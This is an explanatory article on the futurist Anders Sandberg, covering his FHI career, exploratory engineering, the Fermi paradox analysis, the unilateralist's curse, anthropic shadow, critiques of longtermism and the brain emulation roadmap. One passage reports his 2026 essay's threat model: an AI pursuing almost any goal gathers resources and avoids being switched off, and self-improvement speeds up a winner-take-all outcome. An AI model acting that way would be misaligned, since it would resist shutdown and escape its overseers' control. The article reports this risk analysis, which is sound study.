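# Anders Sandberg's influence on existential risk research and the criticisms of his methods

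## Who is Anders Sandberg, and how does he reason about the far future?

Anders Sandberg (born 1972) is a Swedish researcher who studies hypothetical technologies and possible futures. He trained in computational neuroscience, the computer modelling of nervous systems. He then spent 18 years at Oxford, most of them at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Much of Sandberg's best-known work, usually written with colleagues, concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. It also bears on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter greatly, or most of all, in deciding what to do. Sandberg is also a transhumanist. He thinks it is desirable to use technology to extend human abilities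 and lifespan well beyond present limits, and that people should be free to do so.

### Career

The University of Oxford's profile *Anders Sandberg* lists a master's thesis on recognising gestures with neural networks, then a doctorate from Stockholm University, finished in 2003, on neural-network models of memory. The doctorate was formally in computer science. As a student, he chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association from 1996 to 2000. He and Bostrom both belonged to the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, and Bostrom made him one of FHI's earliest hires.

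Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* recounts Sandberg's interview, where he explained some neuroscience to a panel of philosophers and told them he could design websites. He arrived in January 2006. His first post was officially at the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, on an EU-funded project about human enhancement, and his FHI fellowship began in 2007.

FHI began as a three-year project with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, and had three salaried researchers besides its director. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

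People still disagree about why FHI closed. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, blames slow suffocation by faculty bureaucracy. He wrote as an insider and warns at the start that the report "will not be unbiased", though he concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. Ough gives more space to criticism of FHI. A former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, thought FHI had badly harmed itself by being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built its scholars programme, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising how Bostrom delegated and how he handled the university. Oxford gave Ough only a vague statement. Sandberg's report is a good guide to who worked on what at FHI, but it is less reliable on how much that work mattered.

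Sandberg now works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, according to its page *Anders Sandberg*. He joined before FHI shut, as shown by the announcement for his seminar *Serf's up* (2023), which lists him at both places.

### His present view of AI

In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), an essay of 16 November 2026 for the Swedish engineering academy IVA, Sandberg urges people in politics and finance to believe AI companies when they describe what they are trying to build. His main subject is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to make better AI. He cites Anthropic's figures, according to which AI led 1% of the company's research projects in January 2026 and 26% in August, but adds that more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

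Sandberg describes a danger that he and others worked out among futurists in the 1990s and at FHI in the 2000s. An AI could have almost any goal. Gathering resources and avoiding being switched off help with most goals, and most goals are very bad for humanity if pursued far enough. Self-improvement shortens the period in which people can still outwit the machines and makes it more likely that one winner takes everything. Sandberg ranks this among the more probable of the severe AI scenarios, partly because developers who think they must win the race will cut corners on safety. He also thinks people have reason to worry even if they don't believe superintelligence is close, because terrorists, hackers and authoritarian states already use existing AI.

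Two months earlier, Erik Zalitis, host of IT-säkerhetspodden's *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026), had introduced Sandberg as someone who is not worried about AI and considers its problems solvable. Zalitis's "not worried" is hard to reconcile with the essay, though "solvable" fits better. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, recorded around mid-2025, Sandberg pointed out that engineers can build a reliable whole from error-prone parts if each part's error rate is below a threshold, and said he believed something similar might happen with AI.

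### Exploratory engineering

Much of Sandberg's work on the far future starts from exploratory engineering, the use of known physics and engineering to estimate what a technology nobody has built could do. He credits the method to Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, who joined FHI in 2011.

Sandberg described exploratory engineering in Hear This Idea's *Anders Sandberg on Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures* (2023). While an ordinary engineer starts from the materials and budget at hand, an exploratory engineer ignores the budget and asks what materials the laws of physics permit. The engineer then sketches a design in enough detail to check that it would work, adding a safety factor where a quantity is uncertain. Even a design that future engineers would find ridiculous shows that the thing is possible if it works. Since a better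 design can only do more, Sandberg says the method gives lower bounds on what future technology can achieve.

His favourite precedent is a Moon rocket that members of the British Interplanetary Society designed in the late 1930s. Their design relied on the rocketry of the day and used solid fuel, and it could take a person to the Moon and back. After the war they redesigned it using what engineers had learned from the V-2 about liquid fuel. Apollo looked quite different, but they had been right that such a trip was possible. Drexler's book *Nanosystems* takes the same approach. He designed gears out of diamond because diamond was easy to calculate with, while leaving open that a practical nanotechnology might use some other chemistry.

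The method does not provide a date, a price, or the steps needed to build the technology. It also depends on the designer having thought of every constraint that matters. A safety factor covers a number that might be off by a factor of three, but not an effect left out of the calculation. Sandberg does not apply the label to everything he works on. He told Hear This Idea that there is no such proof for whole brain emulation, although he and Bostrom had published a roadmap towards it in 2008. This hypothetical technology would involve scanning a particular brain in detail and running software that behaves as that brain would.

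### Rough numbers for big questions

Sandberg also tends to settle qualitative questions with rough calculations. If one quantity is many orders of magnitude (powers of ten) larger than another, even a badly wrong estimate will not change which is larger. He lists this in the final report among the methods that FHI championed, and his model example is Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". Bostrom argued that someone who wants as much value in the universe as possible should care far more about safety than about settling space quickly, even though every year of delay wastes resources.

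It is easy to see why with made-up round numbers. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years. A delay of ten million years then costs about 1% of it, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth roughly ten million years of haste. If the billion is too high by a factor of a hundred, the answer is still 100,000 years, and safety still wins. (A person who does not add up value across the whole future in this way has no reason to accept the conclusion, however good the arithmetic.)

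Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that if humanity used a hundred times as much energy as it does now, the heat alone would warm the planet by about one degree, however clean the source. Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts. A hundred times that, spread over the Earth's surface, is about 4 watts per square metre, close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. That would cause one degree of warming before feedbacks such as extra water vapour, and perhaps three degrees after them. His figure may therefore be low by a factor of three, but he is still right that waste heat is a trivial problem today and would be a real one for a civilization that used a hundred times as much energy.

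All of this works only while the errors are smaller than the gap between the things compared. When a calculation multiplies many poorly known factors, their errors multiply too and can exceed almost any gap.

### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

The best example of what Sandberg does then is a paper on the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between expecting many alien civilizations and seeing none. People usually get the expectation from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

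- the rate at which stars form
- the fraction of stars with planets
- the number of habitable planets per such system
- the fraction of those on which life starts
- the fraction of those on which intelligence develops
- the fraction of intelligent civilizations that are detectable
- how many years a detectable civilization lasts

Most users of the Drake equation put in one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord, who was also at FHI, argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that this practice creates the paradox. Sandberg did the literature review and the simulations for the paper.

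They begin with a toy example. Suppose the chance that a civilization arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, and all we know about each factor is that it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should then expect 100 civilizations. The probability of finding none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty sky would be very hard to explain.

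The same calculation can be done with a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain factor at random from its range, multiplies the factors together, and repeats this many times to show the spread of results. The galaxy comes out empty in 21.45% of the runs, so an empty galaxy is no longer a mystery, even though our knowledge of the factors hasn't changed.

The two answers differ by more than 42 orders of magnitude even though both give an average of 100 civilizations. This happens because the product of nine uncertain factors is skewed. If all nine happen to be 0.2, the expected number of civilizations is 51,200, and if all nine are 0.05, it is about 0.2. A minority of very crowded galaxies pulls the average up to 100, while the median draw gives only about nine. The chance that a galaxy is empty is practically zero when the expected number is 100 and around 80% when it is 0.2, so the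 overall chance of an empty galaxy comes almost entirely from the low draws. Multiplying nine best guesses leaves those draws out.

Sandberg and colleagues then analyzed the Drake equation itself in two ways. In the first, they randomly recombined other researchers' published estimates for each factor. In the second, they chose distributions based on their own reading of the science. They also asked how much the absence of any sign of aliens should shift the second result. Here "alone" means that the expected number of civilizations is below one in the galaxy, or below 10⁻¹⁰ for the observable universe.

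| Basis of the estimate | Mean number in the galaxy | Median | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own distributions | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |
| The same, given 1,000 nearby stars without a civilization | 2.5 million | 0.19 | 53% | 39% |
| The same, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 0.072 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 99.6% | 85% |

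As in the toy example, the mean (27 million) is far higher than the median (0.32). "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" explicitly presents these figures as statements about how much anyone knows, not as measurements. It cites several earlier attempts to put ranges into the Drake equation, which did not address the paradox, and an argument by the physicist Max Tegmark that has the same general form.

Sandberg and colleagues also find that the empty sky is only very weak evidence that we are about to go extinct, which may be the more useful result for existential risk research. If something nearly always stops life from becoming visible across space, it matters a great deal whether that obstacle is behind us or ahead. They find that the silence should mostly lower our estimate of how often life starts, because that is the factor we know least about. Depending on the evidence used, it cuts the median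 for that factor by anywhere from 7 to 10³⁷ times, but cuts the median lifetime of civilizations by at most a factor of about two. They note that this would change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude, or if the fraction of civilizations that are detectable turned out to be extremely uncertain.

In the paper, the authors answer the objection that the seven factors, which they treat as independent, may be correlated. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had shown that enough correlation between such factors affects this kind of reasoning about obstacles ahead of us and behind us. For instance, life might spread from planet to planet, or gamma-ray bursts might sterilise a whole region at once. The authors modelled both cases and found a modest effect.

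Their distribution for the origin of life looks more vulnerable. They centre it on one start per habitable planet, which favours alien life, but give it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. In the checks they report on the chance that we are alone, they move the centre of this distribution or fix the other factors at optimistic values, and the results barely change. The width matters more. If they cut the standard deviation to five orders of magnitude and kept the rest of the model, the chance that we are alone in the galaxy would still be near 30%, but the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would fall from 38% to about 1%.

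"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" defends the figure of 50 by arguing that nobody knows how long the right conditions last on a young planet (an uncertainty of about three orders of magnitude), how much suitable material there is (20 or more), or how fast chemistry turns into life. To illustrate the last uncertainty, the paper uses a protein that has to find its folded shape by blind search, which would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the present age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them to. Before evolution, some other shortcut would have had to exist, and the paper calls any such mechanism speculative. A chemist who thinks a shortcut probably does exist will want a much narrower distribution, and will be fairly sure that there is other intelligent life in the observable universe, if not in our galaxy.

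### *Grand Futures*

Sandberg has long been collecting his work on the physical limits of civilization in a book called *Grand Futures*. The EA Forum's page *Anders Sandberg* lists a three-hour podcast about it from October 2020, and in 2023 his interviewers at Hear This Idea described it as upcoming. That year he put it aside for a book that felt more urgent to him, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, about what AI does to law and human autonomy. By the time he spoke to the Future of Life Institute Podcast, the *Grand Futures* manuscript had reached about 1,400 pages, and he was "rebooting" it with newer science and more people to check his claims. In FHI's final report, Sandberg says that most of the results of the institute's research on the subject are to appear in this book, so for now other researchers can check only the separate papers.

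## Which of his ideas did existential risk research and longtermism take up, and who built on them?

Between 2008 and 2016 Sandberg co-wrote three papers whose ideas existential risk researchers still use or argue about. They concern how far to trust a very small risk estimate, what happens when many people can each take a dangerous step alone, and whether our survival distorts the record of past disasters. Longtermists were the main readers of a fourth paper, on how few resources a civilization would need to settle other galaxies.

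### When the argument is shakier than its answer

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Readers have to add the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(A) × P(X|A) + P(¬A) × P(X|¬A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound, ¬A that it is flawed, and the bar means "given". In the paper's example, the argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term is then slightly under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

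A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is wrong may even be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one lithium isotope.

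Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would turn the planet into "strange matter" below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the estimated risk.

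Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had shown this, so the existing safety report should not be the final word. But they praised the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for combining several arguments. The physicists argued that black holes made in the collider should evaporate, and that if they didn't, similar ones made by cosmic rays should already have destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars that we still see.

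Some people had complained that such reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also accept that their own argument may be flawed, but even if there were a 90% chance of that, the estimate in their example would still rise to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

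An estimate of P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is harder to defend. An error in a safety report does not change the physical danger. If someone puts this probability at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total risk is also one in a billion, the same as the report's original figure. The formula separates out this probability but does not provide a value for it, and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to use for the LHC.

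It does rule out one kind of reassurance. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which makes the same complaint about tiny probabilities, reports that Mangano spoke at FHI of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. No human argument is that reliable. (The LHC has since run for years without destroying anything, but we would expect that even if the risk had been one in a million.)

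### Twenty people with the same bad idea

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning agents who can each take a step that affects everyone. They show that if each agent acts on private judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group.

In a hypothetical case, 20 laboratories could each publish the recipe for a dangerous virus. Publishing would do harm, but each lab independently has a 5% chance of judging it a good idea. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that the recipe gets out. This can happen without recklessness or malice, because the most mistaken lab decides whether the recipe is published. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) opens with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder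 may be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people give weight to the judgment of others who could act. They might talk first, vote, or simply defer. If the 20 labs made their mistakes independently and followed a majority vote, the harmful publication would go ahead about once in two billion cases. But if they all misjudge the danger because they read the same misleading paper, the risk is 5% with or without a vote. The voting rule also matters, because if any one lab could veto publication, a beneficial publication that each lab had a 5% chance of misjudging would face a 64% chance of a veto.

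People in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, apply the curse to cases such as leaking information about weapons or one country deciding alone to cool the climate. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history gives the principle little support, and quotes Bostrom and his co-authors conceding that "backtesting" it on the past gives it little support too. The objection is good for everyday life. The 64% applies only to harmful acts, and if most of what lone dissidents and inventors want to do is beneficial, a habit of deference will do more harm than good. The objection is weaker where a single mistake would be permanent, as with an existential catastrophe.

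### A record that only survivors can read

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates of extinction risk based on the geological record are systematically too low, because an asteroid that wiped out our ancestors would have left nobody to find its crater. In their main example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Survivors will typically find eruptions in only about one period out of 11, while the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

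Bostrom and Max Tegmark had already applied the idea in 2005 to disasters that would destroy whole regions of space. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall tried to correct for the same kind of bias when they estimated the natural rate of human extinction.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record needs no correction, because the survivors' knowledge that they survived is also evidence. With the supervolcano's numbers, a species facing a 50% eruption rate would have about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of lasting 100 periods. If the true rate were one in 11, it would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance. Long survival is therefore overwhelming evidence for the lower rate, and this cancels the bias. Thomas acknowledges that one step, about how to treat evidence of who and where you are, will be controversial.

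The estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues holds up against this criticism, since Thomas finds that the uncorrected version was right. "Probing the Improbable" presents the neglect of the same bias as a demonstrated flaw in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider's safety case, but if Thomas is right, it wasn't a flaw.

### Cheap settlement of other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) tried to make the Fermi paradox harder to explain. If civilizations can cross between galaxies, we have to explain the absence of visitors from millions of galaxies, not just our own. They used exploratory engineering and assumed that humans will eventually be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task people can perform.

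Machines first build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into orbit around the Sun, where it is made into more solar collectors to power more mining. Because the growth is exponential, the machines use up Mercury in 31 years, even if turning rock into a working collector takes five years. The collectors power fixed launchers, such as magnetic guns, so the probes need to carry fuel only for braking. Each probe delivers a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. An acorn, which can weigh one gram, grows into a tree that makes more acorns. On arrival, the machine builds more collectors and launches probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

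| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed, 30-gram machine | Solar output needed, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title depend on the 30-gram machine. The 500-tonne figure comes from a much more cautious 1980 design, and even with that design the project would take very little time by cosmic standards.

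Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust as their most vulnerable assumptions. By their formulas, halving the fission rocket's efficiency would make the probe about 300 times heavier and raise the energy required from half an hour of sunlight to about six days' worth, which hardly matters. But if dangerous dust were ten times denser, the number of unshielded probes needed to get one to the most distant galaxies at 99% of light speed would rise from about 30 to more than 10¹⁴. They concede that travel beyond our local group of galaxies would then become problematic.

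They end with a link to longtermism, arguing that if we are alone, humanity's future could be far bigger than people usually think, and we may have a much stronger duty to protect it.

Longtermists have mostly cited the paper to show that settlement is possible, without using its numbers. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cites it as evidence that travel between galaxies is feasible but takes the number of reachable galaxies from Ord's book *The Precipice*. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, finds the paper's case for speeds above 90% of light speed convincing but uses 10% in the model.

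Newberry estimates that the future holds about 10³⁰ lives in expectation, or at least 10¹⁴ if humanity never leaves Earth. The report also describes a sceptic who gives humanity a one in 10,000 chance of filling the solar system and no chance of going further, and it puts this sceptic's expected number of lives at 10²⁸. But Newberry puts a full solar system at only 10²⁷ lives, and multiplying the printed inputs gives about 10²³. Newberry warns that the draft probably contains errors. The sceptic's two figures differ by a factor of 100,000, which would undermine most calculations, but both imply an enormous future.

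### Huge stakes and tiny probabilities

With 10³⁰ lives at stake, even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction seems to do more good than anything else a person could do. Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. A big enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little you believe the stranger.

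In Tarsney's example, a philanthropist with $1 million could save about 333 lives by paying for vitamin A supplements. Tarsney assumes, with a deliberately low number, that spending the same money on existential risk would improve humanity's chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. If we multiply that by Newberry's figure of 10¹⁴ lives on Earth, the money saves two people in expectation, far fewer than the supplements would. With 10³⁰ lives, it saves 2 × 10¹⁶. So on this pessimistic assumption, the case for longtermism depends on settling space, although filling the solar system would be enough.

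Sandberg's orders-of-magnitude reasoning helps with only one of the two numbers being multiplied, the size of the future. The 10³⁰ estimate could be a billion times too high and the project would still do more good than vitamin A. But nobody has measured the other number, the 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ reduction in the probability of extinction. Other estimates that Tarsney collects imply figures as high as 10⁻⁷, five million times larger. This spread might not matter if everyone agreed on the sign, but Tarsney notes that the figure is a difference between two probabilities and can be negative. In that case the money makes extinction more likely, and huge stakes magnify the harm just as much as they would the benefit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg dismissed the pencil example because its good and bad possibilities cancelled out, so a longtermist has to show that those of a project do not. Greaves and MacAskill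 (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, rightly discuss the size of the future and our ability to affect it in separate sections.

The benefit also has to last. In Tarsney's model of space settlement, the longtermist option has the higher expected value only if the chance of a later event wiping out the benefit stays below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% a century. Many estimates of existential risk this century are more than ten times higher, so longtermists need the risk to fall steeply afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against expecting such a fall. Even a small chance of one can be enough to give the longtermist option the higher expected value, but the conclusion then depends on a small probability again. Tarsney concludes that longtermism may need either debatable factual claims or a willingness to act on minuscule probabilities.

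*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds that Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. This is a good reply for a government that could reduce a large risk substantially, but a weaker one for a donor whose million dollars changes the risk by a tiny, unknown amount. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *Limits to Value* that physics makes the value anyone can ever attain finite. This would stop a mugger from raising the promised reward forever, but a promise of 10³⁰ lives is well within the limit.

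### Influence and co-authorship

Sandberg is not the first author of any of the four papers. The 2013 and 2016 papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. Ord is listed first on the 2008 paper and Ćirković on the 2010 one, which suggests that they did the largest share of the work. FHI's way of working makes it hard to say more. In the institute's final report, Sandberg describes the whiteboards in its seminar room as its "shared brains". He also says that FHI tried to start neglected topics and hand them to others once they had matured, which tends to obscure where ideas came from.

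Acknowledgments are better evidence of his influence. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that we could ever affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can see. He says the paper owes "a great debt" to conversations with many people and names eight of them, with "especially" before Sandberg's name. Newberry thanks Sandberg for a smaller contribution, comments on a draft.

Newberry and Tarsney both cite a 2008 survey by Sandberg and Bostrom in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. Tarsney describes it as an informal survey of 19 people at a workshop, so the estimate is weak evidence of the actual risk.

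FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 to work on AI safety. His response to the unilateralist's curse clearly builds on Sandberg's work, because Armstrong did not co-write the original paper. His effective altruism conference talk on space settlement, *The Far Future of Intelligent Life Across the Universe* (2018), developed a subject on which he and Sandberg had written together, so the influence could have run in either direction.

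The evidence that Snyder-Beattie built on Sandberg's ideas is weaker. Snyder-Beattie worked at FHI and wrote about a bias that Sandberg had helped to describe, but he could have got the idea from Ord, his co-author, or from Bostrom, who had published on the same bias in 2005. Sandberg also worked with the mathematician Olle Häggström on a 2017 programme on existential risk in Gothenburg, and with ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. These collaborations show that people in the field wanted to work with him, but not which of his ideas they took up.

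## What did the 2008 brain emulation roadmap start, and how has it held up?

On 26 and 27 May 2007, FHI brought specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology to Oxford to discuss what whole brain emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom combined a paper they had circulated beforehand with the participants' suggestions to make a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Researchers still use its definitions and measure their progress against it. Its forecast of the obstacles to the field has held up less well, and machine learning produced advanced AI before brain emulation could.

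### Copying a brain without fully understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the same outward results as the original, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal processes at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if you asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer would have the memory or report that it didn't.

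The roadmap splits the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them. Software would trace the neurons from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimate how each one behaves. A computer would then run the model, connected to a simulated or robotic body.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that researchers could emulate a brain without knowing how it produces intelligence or consciousness. Researchers would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part responds to the others. If some rhythm of brain activity turns out to be essential for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce that rhythm even if no one knows what it is for. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that researchers would still need some understanding of function, to know which data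 matter and to test the result.

Sandberg and Bostrom's argument assumes what they call scale separation. An engineer can predict how a laser behaves without following every atom in it, because the small-scale details average out. Turbulent fluids don't work like this, since small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain is like the laser at some level between atoms and whole regions, a model built at that level can be an emulation. Otherwise, they say, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone who designs a theoretical technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would test them. Following this rule makes the roadmap more useful and easier to criticise than most writing about the future.

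### The price of each level of detail

The roadmap lists 11 possible levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants expected emulation to need something between levels 4 and 6. Two hoped that a coarser model would be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to include the states or positions of proteins.

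| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Calculations per second | Date, supercomputers | Date, ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons firing | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, voltages and currents within neurons | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
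| 8 | Also proteins and their states | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The estimates come from simple multiplication. The level 4 model of a human brain has about 10¹⁵ connections and performs ten calculations on each 1,000 times a second. That makes 10¹⁹ calculations a second, so the roadmap's figure of 10¹⁸ looks like a mistake. The difference hardly matters, because on the roadmap's trends a tenfold error moves the date by only four to six years. The web edition of the 2025 report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, also gives about 10¹⁹ for a human brain. But such figures are still rough, because the web edition's figure for a mouse brain is 50 to 100 times the one in the full text.

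A bigger problem is that the roadmap labels both columns as the year when $1 million would buy enough computing power, but the supercomputer column starts from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million by the roadmap's own account. Those dates are therefore about seven years too early for a million-dollar project. They were good forecasts of the world's fastest computer, though. The American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022, three years after the roadmap's date.

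Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is detailed enough, computers should be powerful enough for human emulation before the middle of the century. They did not forecast when the scanning and the neuroscience would be ready.

### Where the date 2064 comes from

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) tries to account for computing, scanning and neuroscience. Each of its 100,000 runs randomly picks the level of detail that emulation will require, centred on detailed electrophysiology, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then picks a curve for the future price of computing and finds the year in which the budget buys enough. Serious work on scanning starts at a random time in the next 30 years and succeeds ten years later, give or take ten. When neuroscientists learn to turn scans into working models is much less certain, with a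 standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready.

The results depend heavily on the assumed price of computing:

| Assumption about computing | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Runs in which computers never suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, older data (versions 1.0 and 1.1) | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Levels off, newer data (version 1.2) | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
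| Keeps improving exponentially (appendix to version 1.2) | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None |

The economist Robin Hanson, who had attended the 2007 workshop, objected to the assumption that computing costs would level off. In the early version, the cost of computing approached a permanent floor by about 2040, and the money available for a project never grew. Hanson could believe that progress would slow, but not that artificial computers would always cost more than brains, because brains seem far from the best possible design.

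Sandberg partly answers this objection in version 1.2, where he agrees that physical limits need not set a minimum price and tries a curve without one. Oddly, this delays the median date for emulation by 51 years, because a single exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. He keeps the cap on budgets. He also writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", which is hard to accept given that delay. His warning that the model mostly combines his own guesses is more convincing.

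Other writers have repeated the 2064 figure without the warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 50% chance of emulation by 2064 and credits the 2008 roadmap, which contains no such estimate. The 2064 median covers only the model runs in which emulation arrives. If we include the 20% of runs in which computers never become powerful enough, the chance of emulation by 2064 falls to 40%. The model also assumes that brains can be emulated.

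The model's more useful result may be about warning time. If computing power arrives last, people will see emulated mice and monkeys years before emulated humans. If neuroscience arrives last, a breakthrough could be sudden, and computers might already be cheap enough to run vast numbers of copies. In version 1.2, computing came last in 56% of the runs and neuroscience in 35%.

### Reading more than the wiring

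A brain must be scanned before it can be emulated. Because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap sets the required resolution at 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third. For a human brain, that comes to 1.4 × 10²¹ data points. Electron microscopes could already produce images this detailed in 2008, but they were far too slow. Sandberg and Bostrom roughly estimated that 1,000 microscopes with 1,000 beams each could do the imaging in under four years if only a tenth of the tissue needed full resolution. Slicing the brain would take another 1,000 machines about three and a half years, cutting ten times as fast as machines did in 2008.

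In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 microscopes about five years, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Correcting the software's tracing errors by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. Better AI has since made the corrections much cheaper, and Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that they cost about as much as imaging for pieces of brain around a cubic millimetre in size.

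Even a perfect image of a brain may leave out information an emulation needs. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom call it a major unresolved question whether researchers can infer a synapse's strength and chemistry from its shape. Scanning a dead brain would also lose any activity that had been under way. They think the emulation would lose only its most recent memories as a result, because people have recovered after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity.

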